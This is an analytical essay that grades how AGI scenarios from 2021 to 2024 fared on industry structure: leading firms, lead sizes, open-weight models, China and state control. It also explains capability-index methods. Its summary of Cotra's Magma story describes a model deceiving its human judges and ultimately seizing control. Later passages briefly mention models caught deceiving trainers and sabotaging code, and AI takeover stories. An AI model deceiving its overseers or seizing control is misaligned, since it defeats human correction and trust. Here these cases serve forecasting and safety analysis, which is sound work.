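# How industry-structure assumptions in AGI scenarios written from 2021 to 2024 have fared

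## What the scenarios predict about the industry and how to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Writers have addressed its arrival through probability forecasts and scenarios. A probability forecast puts a number on an event, such as a 30% chance that AI can do some job by 2030. A scenario is a dated, concrete story of how AI might develop, which its author offers as one plausible path. Two well-known scenarios are *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI.

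Every one of these scenarios makes assumptions about how many companies build the best models, how far apart those companies are, and who else can keep up. Policy advice depends on these assumptions. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their models and unpublished methods like military secrets. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a long review of Aschenbrenner's essay, Dubach (2026) objects that such a lockdown does nothing against competitors who work out the same methods themselves. By December 2026 there is a good deal of evidence on whether competitors can do that.

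### Why a detailed story always gets something wrong

A probability forecaster can have a good record without being right about any one event, as long as the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. A scenario writer has no such average to be judged by. Kokotajlo tried to write a "detailed future history", as realistic as he could make it, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Aschenbrenner, in an interview that Dubach quotes, said he tells "the modal story", the single most likely path, "because I think it's important to be concrete and visceral about it".

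A scenario can follow the most likely path and still be unlikely to come true. If a story has five forks and the author picks a branch with a 60% chance at each, no other path is more probable, but the whole story has only about an 8% chance of happening (0.6 multiplied by itself five times). Similarly, an author who makes 35 claims, each 90% likely, should expect three or four to be wrong, and if the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 2.5%. Real claims are not independent. A single judgment about the pace of progress will make a whole run of later claims right or wrong together, so a run of correct claims may reflect only one good guess.

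It makes more sense to check a scenario claim by claim, and to ask which claims the rest depends on, than to ask whether the whole scenario "came true". *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), one reading group's account of Aschenbrenner's essay, reports that he himself expected important parts of his scenario to be wrong. Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's argument to a series circuit, in which one failed component breaks the whole. The argument is that growth in computing power will bring AGI by 2027 or 2028, that AGI will determine military power, and that the state must therefore take over the companies. A wrong date for a product launch would not weaken this argument, but without the first step the political conclusion has no support.

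### Five assumptions and a test for each

Five structural assumptions, as one might call them, recur across the scenarios. Each of them has a test that an outsider can carry out.

| Assumption | What a scenario may take for granted | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading companies | One, a few or many companies build frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date | Count the developers whose best public model is within a fixed distance of the top one, for instance half a year's progress |
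| Size of the leads | The leader is weeks, months or years ahead | Months between the leader and the runner-up |
| Open-weight models | Models that anyone can download and run fade away, or keep pace | Months between the best closed model and the best open-weight one |
| China's position | Chinese developers trail, draw level or depend on theft | Months between the best American model and the best Chinese one, open or closed |
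| Role of government | The US government stays out, regulates or takes charge | A law, order or contract in force that gives it ownership of a frontier company, or power over what the company trains and releases |

The open-weight test and the China test overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A single release from one of these companies can change the results of both tests, but it doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

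The government test needs the most care because nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, differs from steering a company through contracts or controlling it through regulation. Dubach reports that full nationalization had not happened by May 2026 but that defence contracts with AI companies were growing, and he credits Aschenbrenner with a prediction that "did partly land". A grader who scores ownership and contracts separately would record a miss on ownership and a hit on contracts.

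A prediction can end in four ways:

- It *held* if, by the date the scenario gave, the test came out as the scenario described.
- It *failed* if the date passed and the test came out otherwise.
- It is *not yet due* if the date lies ahead, however poor its prospects look.
- *Condition not met* is the verdict on an "if" prediction whose "if" never happened, and such a prediction earns neither credit nor blame.

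The grading has no "partly right" category because a claim that looks half right usually contains two claims. For example, if the claim is "One company will lead by a year", one company may lead, but by more or less than a year.

A prediction's conditions are harder to check than its dates. An invented example is "A foreign developer will match the leading American company by the end of 2026, unless American companies tighten their security." If the foreign developer is still months behind at the end of 2026, the author can point to any new security measure and say that the exception applied. Every large company adds some security measure every year, so the "unless" clause makes it impossible for the prediction to fail. The remedy is to define the exception beforehand, for example as an outside audit finding that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the models. If the developer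 is behind and no company passed such an audit, the prediction failed. If the companies did pass, the verdict is *condition not met*.

### Turning a gap in scores into months

Four of the five tests require a gap measured in time, but benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give AI models scores. Converting scores into time first requires a common scale. A single benchmark is little use over several years because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI maintains a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

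The index gets round this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On the one with the gentle slope (0.08), a model with capability 140 should score 39% and a model with capability 150 should score 59%. On the steep one (0.21), the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.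 Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Only differences between models' scores on this scale are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed two points for convenience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch refits all the scores whenever it adds a result, so it warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. On November 4, 2026, Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model that gives each score a better-founded range of uncertainty (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Within two weeks, Tim H (2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*) objected that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. The new model cannot use these scores as they are, so Epoch trims them to 99.9%.

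The index also combines many skills into one number, so the company that leads on it may not lead in programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark.

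One way to convert a gap in scores into a lag in time is to divide it by the yearly rise in the best score. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025. On the scale they used, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, which gives a lag of a bit over four months. They concluded that several companies were probably a few months apart.

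The alternative is to count the months between the leader first reaching a certain score and the follower reaching it.

The two methods can give different results. In a hypothetical example, a leader releases models that score 100 in January, 106 in July and 112 the following January, a gain of 12 points a year. That second January, a follower releases a model that scores 105. Dividing the 7-point gap by the leader's yearly gain puts the follower 7 months behind. Counting back to the leader's best model that the follower has matched, the one that scored 100, gives 12 months. If the follower had scored 106, it would have matched the July model and both methods would give 6 months, so one more point would cut the first estimate by 1 month and the second by 6.

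The jump happens because models arrive in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to handle this: compare the follower with the next leading model above it, compare it with the next one below, or draw smooth lines through both series and measure the gap between them. Its author prefers the third. In the example, the follower at 105 would be 6 months behind by the first method and 12 months behind by the second.

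Division has weaknesses too, the biggest being that the result depends on which trend is used. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, and 6 points a year for models without that ability. A gap of 7 points is therefore 6 months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. Division also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any measure of AI ability has this property, and likens the Epoch index to IQ. Counting only requires that it be clear which of two models is better.

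Counting, however, measures only past lag. If the leader in the example released a model at 130 tomorrow, division would immediately put the follower about two years behind. The count would stay at 12 months until another model was released, and nobody could yet know how long the follower would need to reach 130.

The disagreement also appears in real data. For each day of the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones. Counting gave an average lag of four months under a lenient rule, which treated an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated fits to resampled data. A stricter rule, which required the open model's central estimate to be higher, gave six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. Reports of "four months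 behind" and "seven months behind" may therefore describe the same models.

Neither method accounts for models that a company has not released. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If the leader in the example were using an unreleased model at 120 internally in that second January, its true lead would be larger than any outsider could calculate. This matters more for scenarios than for most other uses of the index, because several scenarios depend on a company using AI to speed up its own AI research, and it can use unreleased models for that. A follower may also have unreleased models, so the measured gap could err in either direction, though Epoch thinks the published gap between closed and open models is probably too small.

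### What earlier graders found

Others have already graded some of these predictions, but only the LessWrong post on Kokotajlo's scenario, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, gives a full count. It scores every statement about 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could pass for a meaningful prediction, from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. The forecaster Eli Lifland looked at the first version and prompted several changes, but did not vouch for every score.

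The yearly rows add up to 35 claims, of which 19 (54%) were wholly correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. (The post's totals line gives 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7, and a reader who noticed the error gave a total of 37, which is also wrong.) The text was written before ChatGPT existed, and its share of wholly correct claims falls for later years, from seven of nine about 2022 to seven of sixteen about 2024. Every claim graded wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so all the misses were speculative claims.

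More reviewers have graded *Situational Awareness*, but none produced a comparable count. A one-year review from June 2025 compared the essay's growth rates with public data. It found investment, chip production and electricity use on schedule, with more uncertainty about computing power and efficiency, and AI revenue several months behind. It did not grade the politics. In March 2026, for *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's main claims, with two rounds of criticism by Google's Gemini. The check found investment and efficiency ahead of the prediction, benchmark results about level with it, and revenue and the government's response behind. On China, Harris found that Aschenbrenner got most of the specifics right but missed both independent Chinese innovation and the success of open-weight models.

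A reader of that post then built a running scorecard, also with much help from an AI model. In the comments under *How did Leopold do?*, he counted three predictions on track, one wrong and two open. By the essay's second anniversary in June 2026, he had added two that were too early to grade. Dubach, whose evidence runs to May 21, 2026, gave no numbers. He judged that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on their way to doing so, and that most of the political programme was unfulfilled or had been reversed, but he called this verdict provisional. These four verdicts are not fully independent, because they concern a single essay and the scorecard grew directly out of Harris's post.

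### Did the technical predictions really do better?

Sources outside Dubach's review give some support to the contrast he draws. The LessWrong grader also had the impression, though only from skimming Kokotajlo's claims, that the technical ones fared better than those about society. Harris's themes tend to show the same pattern.

Dubach himself says the claim that probably aged worst is a technical one, Aschenbrenner's optimism that AI systems tend to learn what their makers intend. Later experiments caught models deceiving their trainers and sabotaging code. One of the successes on Dubach's technical list is political. Aschenbrenner had warned against building the great computing clusters in the Gulf states, and the US government later approved large chip exports there. He saw the issue coming, but this hardly shows that he foresaw what Washington would do, since he expected the same government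 to take over the companies.

It is also too early to count several of the political predictions as misses. The government project is forecast for 2027 or 2028, so it is *not yet due*. Other predictions were recommendations as much as forecasts. Aschenbrenner called for a coalition of democracies, and a government's failure to follow that advice does not refute a prediction.

Dubach's explanation for his result is better than the result itself. He argues that Aschenbrenner did well where the outcome followed a smooth curve, such as spending or computing power, and badly where it depended on elections, changes of personnel and shifting coalitions. Kokotajlo's record shows the same pattern. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, one of the claims that most impressed the grader was his prediction of the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. One of the worst was that the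 chip shortage would ease because the industry had built "lots of new fabs". That prediction depended on the investment decisions of a few companies, and the grader found that none of the plants opened since 2022 could make the most advanced chips.

The five structural assumptions involve both trends and individual decisions. How many companies can afford to compete depends partly on the cost of computing, which follows a trend, but a handful of executives decide whether the best open-weight developers keep giving their models away. Dubach's account therefore implies that the scenarios should do worse on industry structure than on computing power, and perhaps better than on the US government's actions.

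All these tallies are also less reliable than they look, because the graders knew the outcome when they chose which sentences to grade and how to read them. Their judgments can also shift easily. When a commenter told Harris that $60 billion of revenue against a predicted $100 billion was not so bad a miss, Harris agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording. The LessWrong grader ran a more systematic check by having OpenAI's o3-mini model also score the claims for 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's marks differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average. Some of the difference arose because the model had no web access, but 0.75 is large on a two-point scale.

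Loosely worded predictions are hard to score because they can be read in more than one way afterward. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI systems "will outpace many college graduates". *Retrospective Book Review* judged this absolutely true of homework and exams by autumn 2025, but added that Aschenbrenner had meant more than exams, which made the prediction's accuracy ambiguous. The running scorecard restated it as a claim about knowledge work in general and marked it on track, largely because of a benchmark score. The scorecard's one "wrong" went to the prediction that open-source models would fade. That prediction was right if "fade" means that the very best models stay closed, but wrong if it means that free models drop out of contention. In the comments under *How did Leopold do?*, the scorecard's maker wondered whether "wrong" was too strong.

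## What the scenarios of 2021 to 2023 assumed

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021 for a workshop on stories of this kind. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and continued this way, publishing as far as 2026. He complained that people discussed AI strategy in abstractions, such as whether the future would be "multipolar" (several powers with advanced AI) or "unipolar" (only one). His story has several developers throughout, but he never argues for that assumption, and he writes mostly about the technology and its effect on politics rather than about the companies.

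### Kokotajlo's four companies

Kokotajlo's clearest claim about the industry is set at the start of 2022. By then GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is obsolete, and OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of similar size that also learn from images and perhaps video and audio. He does not rank the four developers, which had three owners because DeepMind already belonged to Google's parent company. He lists no leaders after 2022, so the story does not forecast how many companies would be at the frontier in 2024 or 2026.

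In Kokotajlo's scenario, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and use up a significant share of the chips that Nvidia and its competitors make. Revenue pays back the training costs within a year or so. If both things are true, a handful of rich companies can afford to keep training the biggest models, and few others can start. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and judged that both had come true, since OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 and training costs had passed $100 million. Her comparison leaves out salaries and the cost of running the models for customers, so a company could earn back its training costs and still lose money.

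By 2025 in Kokotajlo's story, training a giant model takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020, and compute costs a tenth as much, so a training run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. Despite the lower cost, startups and small businesses in his 2026 find it much easier to use Google's models than to build their own, and they accept Google's political slant along with the software.

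Mormons are the one group that refuses. They set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client, social network, payment processor and news service. The coalition is short of money and engineers and runs smaller, older models. Its censorship and propaganda are "years behind the state of the art", which is the only lag in the story that is given a length. Because that lag describes the propaganda tools of one poor outsider, it would be a stretch to read it as a forecast that the leading companies would be years ahead of the runners-up.

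The coalition's trouble also depends on Kokotajlo's unstated assumption that nobody gives away a model good enough to spare it the expense. Open-weight models play no part in the story. Gamers download a new version of an AI companion every month, but he doesn't suggest that they get the trained parameters to use as they please. A free model close to the frontier would remove most of the pressure on small firms to use Google's.

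He says little about China. In 2026, chatbots from China, Russia and the Western right are "generally less advanced" than those from the territory of the Western left, but he doesn't say by how much. The day after posting, he added a note that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year, about a fifth of the global figure he had found, but he left the ranking unchanged.

No government runs an AI project in any year of the story. Governments fight over chips, spread propaganda with AI, and pass patchy, often poorly enforced rules against other people's AI propaganda. The absence of a state project is weak evidence about what Kokotajlo expected, since a short story leaves out most things. But he also says explicitly that by 2026 the US and many other Western governments are "gears-locked", because their politicians are products of the same polarized internet as everyone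 else. This is hard to reconcile with any scenario in which Washington takes decisive control of the companies.

The story ends just before a government takeover would have mattered most. In a later comment on it, Kokotajlo explained that in his unfinished draft of 2027, the AI systems take over, with explosive technological change around 2027 to 2029. On that timetable, a gridlocked government would have had about a year to take charge if it wanted to.

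### Chips, factories and the split internet

In Kokotajlo's story, China and the United States are in "a full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. The United States actually imposed its controls on chip exports to China in late 2022, and *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay on Kokotajlo's later work, lists the date among his mistakes. Collier also reads the story as putting the battle in 2024, though she credits him with foreseeing it. Both readings are a bit strict, because Kokotajlo wrote that the battle was under way in 2024, which was true, and didn't say when it began. The prediction *held*, although anyone who had used the story to plan for 2022 would have been unprepared for the controls.

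He added that the battle "isn't really slowing down overall hardware progress much". This claim is about chips worldwide, so it could be true whether controls hurt Chinese developers badly or hardly affected them.

His forecast that new chip factories, or fabs, would ease the chip shortage by 2024 failed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counted seven new fabs between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI. Collier recalls that nearly all the planned fabs were late, and she doubts that any were producing in 2024. The two accounts disagree about how many fabs were working, but neither supports the idea that new fabs ended the shortage. Collier says it got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need.

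Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026 is awkward to grade as a single claim. He wrote that the world would be in "a new chip shortage", with heavy investment in fabs that take years to build. There is a shortage, but the old one never ended, so the predicted shortage *held* and the predicted recovery before it *failed*.

Kokotajlo also thought that AI would help design chips by 2024, so chipmaking would need less human talent and time, and newcomers could enter more easily. He called the effect small but growing. When Collier suggested that he had overestimated both this effect and the speed of building fabs, he agreed, adding that his predictions had too few numbers for anyone to say how wrong he had been.

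He did not accept Collier's wider suggestion that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He answered that his story had no self-driving cars and that, if anything, he had been too cautious about the spread of AI. His story had hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he said the real number was already in the billions. Collier replied that she had not been talking about the spread of chatbots. She has a point about the fabs, though one wrong prediction is weak evidence for a general rule. The error matters for industry structure because scarce chips favour companies that can pay in advance for large orders. Slow fab construction should therefore have made it harder for newcomers to reach the frontier than it is in his story.

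The prediction of a split internet failed too. By 2026, in the story, most people live online in one of four territories: those of the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. China had walled off much of its internet long before 2021, so the new part of the prediction was the split within the West. In early 2025, a commenter under *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* asked what Kokotajlo would change. Someone who was evidently Kokotajlo replied, half-joking, that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social might still put things "basically on track". By 2026 he had given this up, telling Collier that the prediction had failed because plenty of left-wing users had stayed on Twitter, now called X, and the rival networks that did appear had not needed AI to bring them about.

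He says he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him to be left-wing and to be using their moderation rules to steer debate. He assumed they would do the same with AI within five years and provoke their opponents into building separate systems. Instead the practice went out of fashion, some companies moved towards Trump, and others became more neutral.

Collier's second reason is that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give rather similar answers to many political questions, apparently because they learn from similar text. A Chinese developer told her that the official line is a crude outer layer on models that otherwise resemble everyone else's, and Musk's company xAI has had limited success in giving its Grok model different politics. Kokotajlo was not fully convinced. He said that a company that wanted to shift opinion would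 slant its model's answers very slightly, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. He still thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda overall. If Collier is right, more AI companies need not mean more separate information worlds, which was the link the story relied on.

Kokotajlo judged that, overall, reality had come closer to his story than even he expected. He based this mostly on the technology. He had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that reason in notes to themselves, then agents, and he got the dates roughly right. He and Collier talked about chips, propaganda and the personalities of chatbots, but hardly discussed how many companies lead or how far apart they are. The story's good reputation is therefore weak evidence that he understood how the industry would develop. However, he had challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story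 written in 2021 that did better.

### Magma, the only company in the story

The next two texts look at first like predictions of a monopoly. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) tells the story of a company called Magma that trains a single model called Alex. "Transformative" AI here means AI powerful enough to set off an explosion of scientific and technological progress. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it when human judges like the results. Because the judges make mistakes, Alex sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, and it learns to look well behaved. Magma then puts huge numbers of copies to work on research, people lose track of what they are doing, and the copies eventually do best by seizing control.

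Ajeya Cotra called her scenario simplified and, in its exact form, "very unlikely to come to pass". She expected slower progress, with different models specializing in different kinds of work and companies training them continuously over many years. She used the simple version because it made the argument easier to follow, and because she thought it most likely to be roughly accurate if transformative AI came very soon. She put the probability of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%.

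Magma has rivals, although Cotra never names them or says how far behind they are. She mentions them when she considers why Magma would not just switch Alex off after a bad sign. She writes in a footnote that unless Magma has "an arbitrary lead" over other companies, refusing to deploy Alex would probably mean that somebody else deploys something similar and perhaps more dangerous. So she assumes only that competitors are close enough to worry about.

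Governments play an even smaller part. Cotra doubted that everyone would stop in time, because somebody, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would race ahead and put pressure on everyone else to keep up. The Chinese Communist Party appears in a list of possible trainers with strong biases, alongside slave owners and opponents of vaccination. The list illustrates how a model could learn to tell its judges what they want to hear, and has no bearing on who is ahead.

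The following month, Holden Karnofsky reused Magma in a series on "nearcasting", his term for considering what people should do about transformative AI if it arrives in a world much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022), Magma's leaders realize that they can probably build transformative AI within a year. They have between six months and two years for extra safety work before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

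This window creates a dilemma for Magma. Deploying too early risks releasing its own AI with goals that nobody intended, while waiting too long risks letting a less careful company deploy first. Waiting would be safe only if the window were unlimited. If there were no window, any delay would leave the decision to a competitor, and most of Karnofsky's advice on training and testing would be useless to Magma.

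The window of "six months to two years" is a different quantity from the measured lag between the leading company and the runner-up. Karnofsky allows that Magma might have its window because it has better methods, people or funding, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. A rival that is two months behind but then spends a year on testing leaves Magma a longer window than one that is eight months behind and releases at once, and benchmarks don't measure how long a rival will wait to release.

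Karnofsky gives governments a larger role than Cotra does. Magma's AI could help them watch for dangerous systems. Magma might also work with a government or an international body to enforce rules on AI developers around the world, possibly by military means, an idea that he says raises many concerns. He later added IAIA, a hypothetical agency that would track AI projects and act against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organization. Magma remains a private company throughout, which governments might regulate but do not own.

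### When a single leader is a prediction

Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky predicted that one company would dominate. Karnofsky wrote that he focused on the leading lab "purely for convenience", and that he would say largely the same about more labs. Magma was a teaching device, so the fact that several companies reached the frontier does not make it a failed forecast.

A scenario can follow an invented company and still make a claim about the industry. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, does this by putting its fictional company's competitors three to nine months behind. A more reliable way to tell whether a single company is only a narrative device is to change the number of companies and see whether the conclusion changes. If three companies each trained their own version of Alex, all three models would have the same reason to deceive their judges, so most of Cotra's argument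 would still hold.

Cotra makes an important exception for the case where other models nearly as intelligent as Alex already exist, since people might use them to help supervise it, and they might do a better job than humans. She is sceptical, because it is far from obvious how to make this work and there might be little time to try. Still, the exception means that assuming a single model is not an entirely harmless simplification. Having several frontier models could make her story less likely by supplying more supervisors, or more likely by increasing the pressure to deploy, and she doesn't try to work out which effect would be larger.

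The number of companies in Karnofsky's scenario can vary, but the window is fixed. He stipulates the window so that he can ask what Magma should do, so it would be wrong to mark it as *held* or *failed*. Two readers treated it the same way in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it’s developed*, a reply to Karnofsky. They estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 25% and 56%, and left the likelihood of the nearcast's assumptions for further research. Their percentages assume the scenario, so a real-world forecast would also need an estimate of how likely a company is to find itself in Magma's position.

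Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) starts with a researcher at "MoogleBook", a fictional company whose name combines those of real technology firms. Branwen wrote it to show how a sudden AI takeover could arise from methods that already existed in 2022, and the company is only the setting. The story contains no industry forecast to assess, so the table below leaves it out. A blank cell means that the text makes no assumption on that point.

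| Text | Date | Number of leading companies | Size of the leads | Open-weight models | China's position | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | August 2021 | Four with comparable models in 2022; no count for later years | No gap among the four; one small outsider's propaganda tools are years behind in 2026 | | Chatbots "generally less advanced" in 2026 | Chip controls and tariffs by 2024; patchy regulation and gridlock by 2026; no state AI project |
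| Cotra | July 2022 | One, to simplify the argument; unnamed rivals exist | No figure; rivals close enough to create pressure | | | An authoritarian government might join the race |
| Karnofsky | August 2022 | One, "purely for convenience" | Six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy, as a condition of the story | | | Possible partner in enforcing rules on all developers |

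## What the scenarios of 2024 assumed

Cotra and Karnofsky assumed that one company had a lead because their scenarios required it, while Aschenbrenner tried to explain how leads arise. In June 2024 he argued that the best AI companies would soon pull far ahead of everyone else because they had stopped publishing their methods. He based his predictions about China on this argument, as well as his claim that the US government would have to step in.

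### Secret methods and a few leaders

Until about 2022, AI companies published most of what they learned, and a newcomer with money and chips could reproduce their work. By 2024 the leading companies were keeping their methods secret. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that this secrecy would matter more and more because the companies were running out of good internet text to train on, a problem he called the data wall. To get past it they would need new techniques, such as having a model practise on problems and learn from its own attempts. One company might find such a technique and pull ahead, while another that looked equally strong in 2024 got stuck. Open-source projects would have a much harder time because they could no longer rely on published methods.

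Aschenbrenner estimated the value of these algorithmic secrets from how fast methods improve. He calculated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, two years of secret progress are worth a cluster of chips ten times as large, and four years are worth one a hundred times as large. His range of 10 to 100 times roughly reflects his expectation that American companies would be years ahead by default. Even at the bottom of the range, a rival without the secrets would need a $1 trillion cluster to match what the leader did with $100 billion. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs only about threefold.

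The multiplier is mostly a lead in time expressed as computing power, so it isn't evidence that the lead will exist. At the same rate of progress, a rival six months behind would need only 1.8 times the computing power to make up for the secrets it lacks, and a rich company can buy the extra chips. The larger figures require rivals to stay two to four years behind. Aschenbrenner expected that because, he argued, nearly all frontier research now happened inside companies that had stopped publishing, and the next breakthroughs would matter as much as the invention of large language models had.

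In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted divergence "between labs, between countries, and between the proprietary frontier and open source models". In a footnote to *IV. The Project*, his chapter on the government's role, he put the number of leading players at "2-3 or so", because the largest clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the key methods would be secret. He expected open models to lag a couple of years behind but still help spread the benefits of AI. Graders can check that lag against a number, but he predicted only that the gap between American companies would grow, without saying how many months would separate the first from the second.

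### China's two routes to the frontier

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be at best level with those of second-tier American companies, and he thought many were copies. His example was Yi-34B, which seemed to have the architecture of Meta's freely available Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. Another Chinese model, Yi-Large, looked about as good as GPT-4 but came out more than a year later. He still thought China had a clear path to competing by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms.

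To outbuild the United States, China would need chips and electricity. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, like Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's best AI chip was perhaps two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. But chip manufacturing is a small part of the cost of a data centre. By Aschenbrenner's figures, making the chip, including its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of Nvidia's price, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add at most about 24% to the total. He thought China had the advantage in electricity. The trillion-dollar cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

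None of this would be enough against a rival with methods equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute, so the argument depends mostly on theft. Aschenbrenner considered the objection that stolen methods are useless without the hands-on experience to apply them. He answered that Chinese developers already knew how to run large training jobs but would lack the recipe, which someone could pass on in an hour-long call.

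But if the recipe is so short, and the people receiving it are good enough to use it at once, they may also be good enough to find it, or something like it, themselves. Aschenbrenner gave little reason to think they couldn't, except that China didn't seem to have driven any of the recent key breakthroughs.

His forecast for China was also conditional, with China making an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He thought it prudent to assume this would happen, though he allowed that Beijing might be incompetent or smother the technology with regulation.

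### Why a startup could not stop the theft

A thief could take a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the methods used to make it. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but that stealing the weights of a model that could do AI research would be a disaster, because China could run many copies of it and catch up at once. He thought the methods needed protection immediately, because AI companies were already inventing the ones that would lead to AGI.

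Aschenbrenner thought security at the companies was terrible. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected company, admitted to being at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would hold off a country like North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the strongest states. According to an indictment he quoted, a Google employee had stolen AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them.

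Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could learn to keep their methods secret, as some trading firms do even though an employee could give the methods away in an hour's conversation. Poor security doesn't prove that only a government can do better, and he didn't claim that it did. Perhaps only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them. That would probably be enough against ordinary industrial espionage.

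Aschenbrenner's case for the state concerns a later period, when China's intelligence services make AI their first priority and spend billions of dollars on stealing it. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China would then probably get the weights even if the companies ran a crash programme of their own, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10%. The measures Aschenbrenner had in mind included disconnecting data centres from outside networks, guarding them like military bases, and having researchers accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

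Companies also have a commercial reason to delay strict security. If it slows research by 10%, a company that adopts it alone loses ground to its competitors. The country would still be better off with the slower research than with having all its secrets stolen.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead over China so that it would have time for safety work. A lead of one or two years would let it spend an extra six months checking its systems at the most dangerous moment, when AI had begun to speed up its own development. If the lead were only one or two months, he thought, neither side would dare to pause. Karnofsky had assumed that Magma would have this time, but Aschenbrenner thought the United States would need its government to secure it.

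### The Project and its dates

Aschenbrenner called the government's effort The Project, and he insisted that his main claim was a prediction rather than a recommendation. He expected AI to alarm Washington as Covid had. In late February 2020 almost nobody took the threat seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. With AI, the alarm would perhaps follow a frightening demonstration, such as an AI breaking into critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies.

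He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it had been with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee that did little, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

The table lists Aschenbrenner's claims about the industry and the state, with periods counted from June 2024. *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes that he attached no probabilities to them.

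| Claim | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Within 12 to 24 months, so between June 2025 and June 2026 | Security does not improve |
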